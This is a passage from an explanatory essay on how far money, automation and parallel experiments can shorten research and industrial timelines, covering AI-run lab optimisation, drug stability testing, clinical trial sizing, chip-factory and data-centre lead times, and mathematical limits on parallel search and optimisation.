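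The six-month protein project by Ginkgo and OpenAI could have been shortened far more. Smith, Wong and colleagues planned 20 hours for each reaction (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*), so six rounds required 120 hours of reaction time, or five days out of about 180. Between rounds, people reformulated chemicals that the machines dispensed unevenly, bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract and the DNA. The laboratory also ran 480 plates of samples, too many to handle at once. With enough machines and everything prepared in advance, the same six rounds might take a week or two, but some of the preparation depended on earlier results and could not have been done beforehand.

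The project made the protein at a cost of $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best published result. A large improvement came in the round after people had changed the extract and the DNA, and after GPT-5 had gained access to the internet and to the paper reporting the $698 result. Not all of the saving can therefore be credited to faster experiments designed by AI.

Other laboratories report rounds that range from an hour to several days. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the settings of a metal 3D printer in about an hour per round. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* cites an automated platform that improved an enzyme over several rounds in ten days. The enzyme rounds take longer because they need new DNA and a way to make the protein, often living cells, while printed metal cools in moments.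 *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports a larger speedup, in which a laboratory found a record-breaking catalyst in 5 weeks instead of 60. But the 60 weeks is an estimate of how long conventional work would have taken, and much of the gain came from scientists correcting the AI's model by hand, which led to better experiments.

These projects also suited automation because each had a number to improve, like cost per gram. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* makes the same point about directed evolution, which improves proteins through repeated mutation and selection and works only when researchers can measure progress towards their goal. Much research has no such number, and problems arise that nobody thought to measure. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment.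 Repeating the experiment faster with a robot would have produced more ruined results unless the robot could also detect the leak.

### Testing with heat

Some slow processes go faster when they are warm. A drug company that wants to know whether its tablets last for two years can store them hot and measure how quickly the active ingredient breaks down. The Arrhenius relation connects the rate k of a chemical reaction to the temperature:

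k = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), A is a constant for the reaction, and E is its activation energy, the energy barrier that molecules have to get over to react. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate at the storage temperature removes A and gives the speedup:

speedup = e^((E/R) × (1/T_storage − 1/T_test))

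Suppose E is 83 kilojoules per mole, a common value for drug breakdown. Moving the tablets from 25 °C (298 K) to 40 °C (313 K) then makes the reaction about five times faster, so six months in the warm cabinet cause about as much breakdown as two and a half years on the shelf.

The answer depends heavily on E. If the true value is 50, the speedup is only 2.6, and six months of testing represent 16 months of storage. A company that had assumed 83 would promise a shelf life almost twice as long as the test supports. Hotter tests save more time but make the inference weaker. With E at 83, the formula gives a speedup of 34 at 60 °C, but at that temperature a coating may melt or a protein unfold, causing the tablets to fail in a way they never would at 25 °C. A different breakdown reaction, too slow to matter on the shelf, may also take over. Regulators therefore also want tests at normal storage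 temperature, usually for at least a year before approval, and companies continue them while the drug is on sale.

Heat is of little use for speeding up biological processes. *E. coli* grows fastest at around body temperature or slightly above, and further warming damages its proteins. Warming the participants in a clinical trial would not reveal a drug's ten-year effects any sooner.

### Early markers in place of late outcomes

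The usual way to shorten a medical trial is to measure something that changes early and predicts the outcome that matters. Trials of HIV drugs typically measure the amount of virus in the blood after 48 weeks, instead of waiting years to see who develops AIDS. This works because the virus causes the disease and earlier trials showed that patients whose virus levels fell on treatment stayed healthier.

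A marker that predicts an outcome well can still mislead doctors about a treatment. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, in about 1,500 patients whose heartbeat had already improved on the drugs. Of the 755 who stayed on them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. A trial that measured only heartbeats would have finished sooner, but doctors would have wrongly concluded from it that the drugs worked.

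### What money buys in a clinical trial

After the preparations, a trial has to enrol patients and then follow each one until the outcome can appear. Money can shorten enrolment. Suppose a trial needs 3,200 patients, each followed for 24 months, and each hospital enrols two patients a month.

| Hospitals | Enrolment | Follow-up of the last patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 months | 24 months | 64 months |
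| 160 | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1,600 | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |

Adding 120 hospitals shortens the trial by two and a half years, but adding another 1,440 shortens it by only nine more months. No number of hospitals would bring the total below 24 months. Real trials gain less from extra hospitals, because each one needs contracts, ethical approval and trained staff before it can enrol anyone.

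The number of patients a trial needs depends on how well the drug works. In a simple trial, one group of n patients takes the drug and another group of n takes a placebo. The standardised effect d is the difference between the groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much outcomes vary between patients. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, a drug that lowers it by 15 points has a d of 1.0, and one that lowers it by 1.5 points has a d of 0.1.

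Chance alone makes the two averages differ. The size of that error, also in standard deviations, is √(2/n). By convention, researchers count a result as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times the error, which limits false alarms to 5%. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which adds another 0.84. The effect therefore has to be at least 2.8 times the error:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 16/d². A drug with an effect of 0.1 needs 1,600 patients in each group, and a drug with an effect of 1.0 needs 16. The 40 hospitals in the example would take 40 months to enrol enough patients for the weak drug and less than two weeks for the strong one.

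Trials of strong drugs can also use a shorter follow-up. Suppose a drug's effect grows steadily and reaches 1.0 after 24 months. At six months it is 0.25, which a trial with 256 patients per group could detect, so the company can pay for more patients and save a year and a half. If the effect reached only 0.1 after 24 months, it would be 0.025 at six months, and detecting it would take 25,600 patients per group. When a trial counts events such as infections, enrolling more people also produces the required number of events sooner, which helped the COVID-19 vaccine trials. Enrolling more patients still can't show whether the benefit lasts or reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

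Safety testing sets a minimum size and length for trials that doesn't shrink as drugs become more effective. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. For drugs that people will take for years, international guidelines also call for at least 100 patients to be treated for a full year. People could change that rule, but they would then know less about the drug. So if AI designs much more effective drugs, trials could become much smaller and somewhat shorter, but drugs for long-term use would still need long-term observation.

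### Why trials against ageing stay slow

Even a very effective drug for slowing ageing would be hard to test quickly, because its benefit builds up only as people age. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age. Imagine a drug that halves the speed of ageing from the day treatment starts, tested on people of about 70, of whom 2% die each year. After one year, the treated group is biologically half a year younger than the untreated group, and its death rate is only 4% lower. After eight years, it is four years younger, and its death rate is 29% lower.

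With the same conventions as before, a one-year trial that counted deaths would need about three million people to detect this drug's effect, while an eight-year trial would need about 5,000. The drug in this example is far more powerful than anything known to work in humans. A drug that slowed ageing by a tenth would need a much larger or longer trial. One that also repaired existing damage would be easier to test, because it could lower the death rate soon after treatment began.

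Researchers hope to use early markers here too, such as "epigenetic clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on the DNA. These clocks predict who is likely to die sooner, but irregular heartbeats did too, and they proved a poor substitute for measuring deaths. To trust a clock as a substitute, researchers would need to know that people live longer when a treatment slows it. They could test this within months on stored blood from old trials if one of those trials had tested a drug that slowed human ageing, but no drug has yet been shown to do so. The first convincing test may therefore require a long trial of the kind the clocks were meant to replace.

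## Construction lead times and manufacturing ramp-up

An AI company that wants more computers can wait years for them, even though nothing in a factory has to grow or age. Someone has to build a chip factory, equip it, learn to make working chips in it and package those chips with memory. Meanwhile, other companies build the data centre and supply it with electricity. The table follows these steps in order. The figures for memory, transformers, turbines and grid connections come from the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Those for lithography, wafers and packaging are typical of the industry.

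| Step | Typical duration | What causes most of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Build a chip factory | About 2 years, or over 3 with permits in some countries | Building work, institutional delay, a shortage of experienced builders |
| Get and install an advanced lithography machine | A year or more to build, up to 6 months to install | Shortage, then assembly and adjustment |
| Process one wafer | About 3 months | Partly a minimum duration, partly queues inside the factory |
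| Raise the share of working chips | A year or more | Repeated passes through the factory |
| Package and test the chips | Several weeks | Shortage of packaging capacity in 2025 |
| Add high-end memory capacity | About 2 years for a new factory | Shortage |
| Build the data centre | 18 to 24 months | Building work |
| Get a transformer | 2 to 3 years | Queue caused by a shortage |
| Get a gas turbine | About 5 years | Queue caused by a shortage |
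| Connect to the grid | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places | Queue, institutional delay, building work |

### The same factory in different countries

Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, puts the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Semiconductor Digest reports that one very large factory in Taiwan took about 20 months. Concrete cures no faster in Taiwan, so curing time doesn't explain the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes it to slow American permits, which are an institutional delay, and to crews that don't build around the clock, which a company can change by paying for night shifts.

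Historical averages differ much less. *No Permits No Fabs*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, covers 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce lists the study's average times from groundbreaking to production as 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 736 in the United States and 781 in Southeast Asia. The American average is only 82 days longer than the Taiwanese one. These averages leave out time spent obtaining permits before groundbreaking, and they include many factories smaller and simpler than today's. Exyte's much larger gap therefore probably comes from the time before groundbreaking and from the difficulties of recent large projects. CSET says environmental, health and safety rules slow construction but serve important purposes, so removing this delay would mean losing some of their benefits.

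A lack of experience can add years to construction. The chipmaker TSMC's first factory module in Arizona took around five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with its usual two or so, because of labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. TSMC has since found reliable contractors and plans to build later modules at close to its Taiwanese pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that few American builders had the necessary experience, because nobody had built large chip factories in the country for over 20 years. So about three of the five years were not physically necessary, although money alone could not have removed them at once.

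Taiwan's 20 months is only an upper limit on the minimum construction time, because even the fastest builders may have slack. Concrete usually reaches its rated strength in about four weeks, and builders often continue above it sooner, so curing explains little of the total. Most of the time goes to a long sequence of ordinary work. Crews build the foundations, then the frame, then the cleanroom, and then connect the machines to power, water and gases. Semiconductor Digest reports more than 50,000 such connections.

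### Lithography machines and the wafer's three months

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns on them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine takes a year or more to build, partly because its mirrors need months of polishing. The largest model arrives in about 250 crates, and installing it can take six months. A chipmaker can order the machine while the factory is still under construction, so most of the lead time doesn't delay the factory's opening, but installation can't start until the cleanroom is ready.

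The wafer then goes through hundreds of steps, and more than a thousand for some advanced chips. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive layer, print a pattern, etch away material, add new material and clean the surface, then repeat the sequence for the next layer. The steps are dependent because each layer sits on the one below. A second factory would double the number of wafers in progress, but each wafer would still take about three months.

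Much of that time is waiting for a free machine. For a single machine with random arrivals and processing times, queueing theory gives the average wait:

waiting time = processing time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50%, the average wait equals the processing time. At 70% it is 2.3 times as long, and at 90% it is nine times as long. Real factories have several machines for many steps and plan arrivals carefully, so their queues are shorter. Even so, a wafer commonly spends two to four times its processing time in the factory, so a three-month pass may contain only three to six weeks of processing.

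A chipmaker could shorten each wafer's time in the factory by buying more machines and leaving them idle more often, but this is expensive when one lithography machine costs more than $200 million. A cheaper method is to process a few urgent wafers ahead of the rest. This can roughly halve the urgent wafers' time, but the factory can't give every wafer priority.

### Ramp-up and the cost of each correction

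A finished building full of machines doesn't yet produce many good chips. **Ramp-up** is the period in which a new factory climbs from its first output to full output at an acceptable defect rate. The *yield* is the share of chips that work. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a chip, then

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A chip of 2 square centimetres with one defect per square centimetre has a yield of e^(−2), or 14%. Halving the defects raises it to 37%. The formula also explains why large AI chips are harder to make. With the same defects, a chip of 8 square centimetres would have a yield of 0.03%.

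Engineers often learn about a defect only when the wafer is finished and they can test its circuits. They then find the cause, change the process and start new wafers, whose results arrive a full pass later. In an invented example, a pass for the 2-square-centimetre chip takes three months, and engineers make four corrections, each of which halves the defects.

| Corrections so far | Defects per square centimetre | Yield | Result arrives, if each diagnosis takes a month | Result arrives, if diagnosis is instant |
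|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14% | month 3 | month 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | month 7 | month 6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 61% | month 11 | month 9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 78% | month 15 | month 12 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 88% | month 19 | month 15 |

Running more wafers makes faults easier to diagnose. Suppose a fault ruins one wafer in a hundred. A batch of 25 has only a 22% chance of containing at least one ruined wafer, while a batch of 300 has a 95% chance. Engineers can also try several settings on different wafers in the same pass. But a batch of 300 still takes three months to process, as would a batch of 30,000. In the example, perfect diagnosis saves four of the 19 months, and the other 15 are five consecutive three-month passes.

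Running more wafers during ramp-up also means that an undetected fault can affect more of them. A factory that starts 1,000 wafers a week has about 13,000 in progress at any time, because each takes 13 weeks. When engineers discover a fault in an early step, most of those wafers have already been through it.

Waiting for a full pass is the worst case. Inspection between steps can reveal some defects within days, and engineers can run test wafers through only the steps they want to study. They can also keep some partly finished wafers in reserve. If the fault lies in the last month of processing, they can apply the correction to those wafers and see the result after one month instead of three. Giving the test wafers priority saves more time. If it halves the pass to six weeks, the five passes in the example take seven and a half months.

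A company can sometimes avoid repeating this learning in each new factory. Intel's "Copy Exactly" method reproduces the machines and settings of a working factory, so the new factory starts with the corrections already made. The long ramp-up then applies mainly to new processes. An AI could shorten it by diagnosing faults quickly, but it would save more time by finding several faults in the same batch of wafers, because each avoided pass through the factory saves three months.

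### Memory and packaging

Before a working AI chip can go into a server, another factory has to package it. Packaging puts the chip in a protective casing with its power supply and cooling, and for AI chips it also places stacks of fast memory beside the processor. This takes weeks when the factory has a free slot. The IEA describes packaging capacity as a constraint in 2025 and memory as one from the second half of that year.

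Demand for memory rose quickly because each AI system needs much more of it. Leading systems contained less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will contain more than 1,000 by 2027. The high-bandwidth memory they use also takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply in late 2025, and memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

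Higher prices can't quickly increase the supply, because that takes new factories, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Manufacturers also have to decide that building is worth the risk, since a memory maker that doubles its capacity just as the boom ends could lose billions. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, says makers of bottleneck equipment are wary of building many new factories and will mostly expand existing ones.

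### The data centre and its power

Building the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Getting power to it takes an average of four years from the developer's first request, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Queueing doesn't explain the whole increase, because projects are now much larger and need more new equipment, but four years is clearly not the minimum.

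The wait for a grid connection includes the time a utility needs to study whether the grid can carry the new load, order equipment, build lines and substations, and obtain approvals. The studies take longer when many developers apply at once. The IEA reports that in Texas, connection requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's highest demand ever was 85 GW. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but the grid operator still has to consider them.

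Grid operators can shorten this part of the wait by changing their rules. Some now demand larger deposits or connect whichever project is ready first. Others offer a "non-firm" connection, under which the data centre agrees to use less power when the grid is short. The operator can then connect the data centre before upgrading the grid to handle the few hours a year when demand is highest.

Equipment delivery is harder to speed up. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and buildings, now take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the biggest take 144. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites these figures from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. In 2021 buyers typically waited about a year, so more than half of the current wait is probably time spent in a queue.

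Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity from gas, but they then have to queue for turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA also estimates that these developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they use, because turbines break down and the demand of AI servers changes quickly. If many developers generate their own power, doing so may not be faster than waiting for the grid.

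The fastest projects avoid most of these queues. By its own account, the company then called xAI set up its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory building and mobile gas generators. The whole project took less time than the 150 days Epoch AI assumes, when it lacks better evidence about a site, for wiring, racks and networks between a finished roof and the start of operation. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 then doubled its computing power between September 2024 and February 2025.

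Few developers can find a suitable empty factory, but new sites have also been built quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to first power on site in under two years, though reaching full size takes longer. Some of the world's biggest data centres have started up in half the time that the average American project waits for power alone. Their developers chose places with spare power, arranged their own supply or had ordered equipment early.

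When parts of a project run in parallel, the slowest one sets the completion date. Suppose an American company plans a data centre whose chips will come from a factory that doesn't exist yet. The chips take 41 months: 24 to build the factory, 15 to ramp up production and two for packaging. The building takes 24 months and the power 48, so the project takes 48. If power took only 18 months, as it did for some projects in 2022, the project would take 41 months because of the chips. If the company also bought its chips from an existing factory, which Epoch AI estimates takes about half a year for orders of up to $1 billion, the building would be the slowest part and the project would take 24 months, half the original time, without any builder or machine working faster.

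### What limited growth in 2026

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA named slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on data-centre growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA found power production and distribution barely keeping up, and counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 GW. Each limit the IEA named is at least partly a queue, a shortage or an institutional delay.

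The IEA's forecasts also suggest that extra money buys little in the short run. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025 and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026. Yet in its report earlier in 2026, the IEA kept its projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 close to the previous year's figure, at 950 terawatt-hours, because bottlenecks made much faster growth unlikely. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November the IEA expected about 1,000 terawatt-hours, an increase of about 5%. Some of the additional spending will produce computers that use less electricity for the same work, and some only covers higher memory prices.

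The most important shortage can change within a year. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 GW of data centres, at 40 sites, that are in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. They forecast over 50 GW of new capacity that year and suggest that chips could become the main shortage. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the industry, and other forecasters expect about half as much new capacity. The IEA cites an estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right about construction, some buildings may well be ready before their chips arrive, although part of the new capacity will power ordinary servers or cooling.

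Despite these delays, computing capacity has grown very fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. A single supplier can grow much faster for a while. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in one quarter.

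Industries can grow fast despite long lead times because companies start new projects before the old ones finish, much as *E. coli* overlaps its rounds of DNA copying. If each factory takes two years to build and there are enough builders to start one every month, a factory can open every month once the first is finished. Starting more factories each month can then increase the number that open each month, after a two-year delay.

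Better chips also let the industry grow faster than its buildings and power supply. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that computing capacity per watt rose about 40% a year. This is close to the IEA's figure of 30% to 40% for leading chips. Useful output can grow faster still. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

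### Orders placed years ahead

If a transformer takes three years to arrive, a company that knows it will need one in 2029 can order it in 2026 and have it on time. Even very long lead times can go unnoticed when everybody forecasts correctly. They cause delays when demand rises faster than expected, because the equipment arriving this year matches what buyers and manufacturers predicted years ago.

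The size of the resulting shortage depends on the lead time. Suppose supply and demand start out equal and the industry orders enough for demand to grow 1.5 times a year, but demand actually grows 2.5 times a year. After one lead time of L years,

share of demand met = (1.5 / 2.5)^L

With a lead time of six months, suppliers can meet 77% of demand when the first corrected orders arrive. That falls to 36% with a lead time of two years and 8% with five years. The forecast was equally wrong in each case, but the error had longer to grow when the lead time was longer. In practice, prices rise and some buyers give up, so the full shortage doesn't appear as a queue. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and advance orders fall short under those conditions.

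Stockpiles can cover a shortage for a while, but only a new source of supply can end one that outlasts them. Chipmakers need helium for cooling and have no equally good substitute. When the 2026 conflict in the Middle East cut off helium from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's total, they used their reserves and turned to other suppliers. The memory industry's reserves ran down in the same way.

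Buyers can protect themselves by ordering more than they expect to need, at the risk of paying for equipment they never use. When a place in the queue is cheap, as it was for many grid connections, these extra orders also make demand harder to forecast. A utility facing 230 GW of requests can't easily tell which 20 or 30 GW to build for. Expensive orders are a better guide to demand because the buyer could lose money on them. Global Data Center Hub reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Chevron risked finding no customer, but its early order saved Microsoft's project about two years of waiting. A company starting a similar project in 2026 without reserved turbines would have to wait about five years for them.

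## What running experiments in parallel can and cannot save

Chevron saved Microsoft's project about two years by ordering turbines before it had a customer for their electricity. Researchers can similarly save time by running experiments before they know which ones they will need. How much time they save depends mainly on whether they can list the useful experiments in advance.

### Searching a known list

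The easiest case is a list of candidates in a known order. Suppose a chemist has a million possible amounts of a catalyst and wants the smallest that makes a reaction work. The largest amount works, and so does every amount above some unknown threshold. If she runs one test at a time, she can test the middle of the remaining list and rule out half of it each time, which finds the threshold in 20 rounds. With nine tests per round, she can space them evenly to divide the list into ten parts. The results show which part contains the threshold, so each round cuts the list to a tenth, and she needs only six rounds.

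In general, p tests divide the list into p + 1 parts, of which one survives. A list of N candidates therefore shrinks to N/(p + 1)^k after k rounds. Setting this equal to one and solving for k gives

rounds = log N / log(p + 1)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

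Cutting the number of rounds from 20 to six takes only 34 extra tests, but cutting it from two to one takes almost a million extra. To halve the number of rounds, the chemist has to square p + 1, where p is the number of tests run in parallel in each round.

Snir's *On Parallel Searching* (1985) proved this rule for computers that look up an entry in a sorted table, using an argument he credits to Gal and Miranker. Wherever the p tests go, at least one of the p + 1 parts must contain 1/(p + 1) or more of the candidates, and the threshold may be in that part, so no placement can guarantee faster progress. A thousand processors therefore search only about ten times as fast as one. Snir also showed that they lose most of this gain if they can't all read the same piece of memory at once, because they need time to tell each other where to look next.

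Ranking candidates by comparing them in pairs follows a similar pattern. In *Tight Comparison Bounds on the Complexity of Parallel Sorting*, Azar and Vishkin found that ranking n items with p comparisons per round, where p is at least n, takes a number of rounds proportional to log n / log(1 + p/n). For a thousand items, going from 1,000 to 31,000 comparisons per round would cut the number of rounds to about a fifth.

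Parallel testing saves much more time when the list has no useful order. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp (Scherer, 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*). If the failure of one material gave no hint about the others, 1,600 workshops could have tested them all in the time one workshop took to test one. The chemist gains less from parallel tests because, even when testing one at a time, each result rules out half of the remaining options.

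The logarithmic rule also assumes that every test gives the right answer. When tests are unreliable, running extra copies can reduce errors without adding a round. If a quick test is right 80% of the time, a laboratory can run 25 copies at once and take the majority result, which is wrong less than once in 2,000 times. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this among the ways a fast-thinking AI could avoid slow tests. The method works only if the copies fail independently. If they all use the same contaminated chemical, they can all be wrong together.

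### When each result decides the next experiment

Often researchers can't write the list, because they need the last result to know what to try next. They could still prepare for every possible result. Suppose each experiment has b possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. To finish k rounds in the time of one, a laboratory has to run the first experiment, all b versions of the second, all b² versions of the third and so on:

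experiments = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(k−1) = (b^k − 1) / (b − 1)

If each experiment has ten possible results, compressing three rounds into one takes 111 experiments, and compressing six takes 111,111. Each further round multiplies the number of experiments by about ten, so the number of rounds a laboratory can save grows only with the logarithm of its resources. A laboratory with a thousand times the resources can save three more rounds.

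The chemist's search is a special case of this. If she runs seven tests at once, she can include the middle test, both tests that might follow it, and all four that might follow those. This does three rounds of halving in one, and seven is the number of tests the formula gives for b = 2 and k = 3.

Preparing every branch works only if researchers can name the possible results. The laboratory that spent six months tracing a failure to a rubber gasket probably wouldn't have listed a leaking gasket among the possibilities. Some experiments also need the physical product of an earlier one, such as an edited cell line, so they can't start until it exists. Even when the options are easy to name, there can be far too many to try them all and keep the best. Trammell points out that an AI model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

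A laboratory can run fewer experiments at once by preparing only for the result it expects. Suppose it predicts each result correctly with probability q and runs a long chain of experiments at the same time, each designed on the assumption that all the earlier predictions are right. The first experiment is always useful, the second is useful with probability q, and the third with probability q². The average number of useful experiments per round is then 1 + q + q² + …, which can't exceed 1/(1 − q). This limit is two if the predictions are right half the time and ten if they are right 90% of the time, however many machines the laboratory owns. Better prediction can therefore speed up the work more than extra machines, although researchers tend to learn less from experiments with predictable results.

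*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests that an AI could sometimes skip a test by taking its ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever is true. Its example is GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory of relativity and another that didn't. This works well for one question with two answers. But six successive questions with ten answers each have a million combinations, and one device can work for all of them only if most of the answers make little difference to its design.

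### How few rounds can be enough

The branching calculation assumes that every result requires a different next step. Mathematicians have studied problems in which different results can lead to the same next step, and some of these problems can be solved in very few rounds.

In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, someone has to choose repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. A doctor might have several treatments and a million patients. The *regret* is the total benefit lost compared with giving everyone the best treatment from the start. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, asked how much larger the regret becomes if the doctor sees results only at the end of each of M batches. In the worst case, for T patients and a fixed number of treatments, it grows roughly as

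regret ∝ T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Batches | Scale of the regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In a trial of a million patients, treating them in five batches works nearly as well as treating them one at a time. For a trial of T patients, about log log T batches are enough, and Gao and colleagues proved that this many are also necessary. Their method gives all the remaining treatments equally often and drops the clearly worse ones after each batch. With three batches, the first ends after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000. The second can be much longer because any bad treatment that survived the first must be only slightly worse than the best, so continuing to give it does little harm. Changing the batch sizes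 in response to results hardly helps.

If the treatments differ by a known minimum amount, a doctor who learned from every patient could reach much lower regret, and matching that takes more batches, about log T. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), adding batches beyond a fixed multiple of log T reduces regret by at most a constant factor. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) extends the log log T result to cases where similar options have similar payoffs, such as nearby doses of a drug.

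These results are encouraging for anyone choosing from a fixed list of treatments, but they assume that the best one is already on it. A doctor who has to see how one treatment fails before inventing the next faces the branching problem again. If each treatment takes two years to show its effect, the doctor can't start the third batch until at least four years after the first.

Choosing a set of options that partly duplicate each other, such as sites for sensors with overlapping coverage, also takes few rounds. The standard method adds one site at a time, choosing whichever adds the most coverage, and guarantees about 63% of the best possible coverage. Balkanski and Rubinstein (2018), in *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization*, came arbitrarily close to that guarantee in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of sites. But Li and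 Liu (2020), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*, proved that the number of rounds must rise steeply as the guarantee approaches 63%.

Results are much less favourable for tuning many settings together, such as the temperatures, times and concentrations in a long recipe. Each query tries one combination and returns a score. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh, 2026) separates the number of queries, which determines the cost, from the number of rounds, which determines wall-clock time if all the queries in a round run at once.

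Balkanski and Singer (2018) proved in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that, for bowl-shaped functions that may have sharp creases, making many queries per round can't guarantee a better result than making one. This holds for up to about n^(1/3) rounds, where n is the number of settings. With one query or many, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Nemirovski published a similar theorem in 1994.

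The proof constructs a function that an algorithm has to learn one part at a time. The function divides the settings into blocks, each with a hidden pattern of pluses and minuses. The score depends only on the block with the highest value, and earlier blocks start with higher values. Until the algorithm has learned the first pattern and used it to bring that block's value down, queries give it practically no information about the second block. If each block has 100 settings, there are about 10^30 possible patterns, so guessing several in advance is infeasible. "Many" queries here means a number that grows as some fixed power of n. With exponentially many, an algorithm could try a fine grid of combinations in one round.

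*Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) describes a parallel method that needs about n^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds to reach an error of ε when there are n settings to adjust. A simple method with one query per round needs about 1/ε². With a million settings and a target error of 0.001, the parallel method takes roughly 10,000 rounds and the simple one takes a million. With a target of 0.1, the simple method needs only about 100 rounds, and the parallel method doesn't improve on that. Parallel queries therefore help when the target is precise, but the work still takes thousands of rounds. Abronin and colleagues cite lower bounds that leave little room for improvement.

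How much parallel queries help depends heavily on the number of settings. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) studies functions that can also have false valleys, where the aim is to find a nearly flat point. With one setting, the number of rounds is inversely proportional to log(P + 1), where P is the number of queries per round. This is the same rule as the chemist's, because the algorithm can close in on the answer from both sides. With enough settings, halving the allowed slope takes 16 times as many rounds, and extra queries don't improve that rate unless their number grows exponentially.

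The lower bounds on tuning all concern worst-case functions. A chemical recipe wasn't designed to be hard to tune, so a real project may need far fewer rounds. The theorems limit how many rounds a general method can save by running more queries at once, but they don't show whether Ginkgo and OpenAI could have managed with three rounds of 12,000 experiments instead of six rounds of 6,000.
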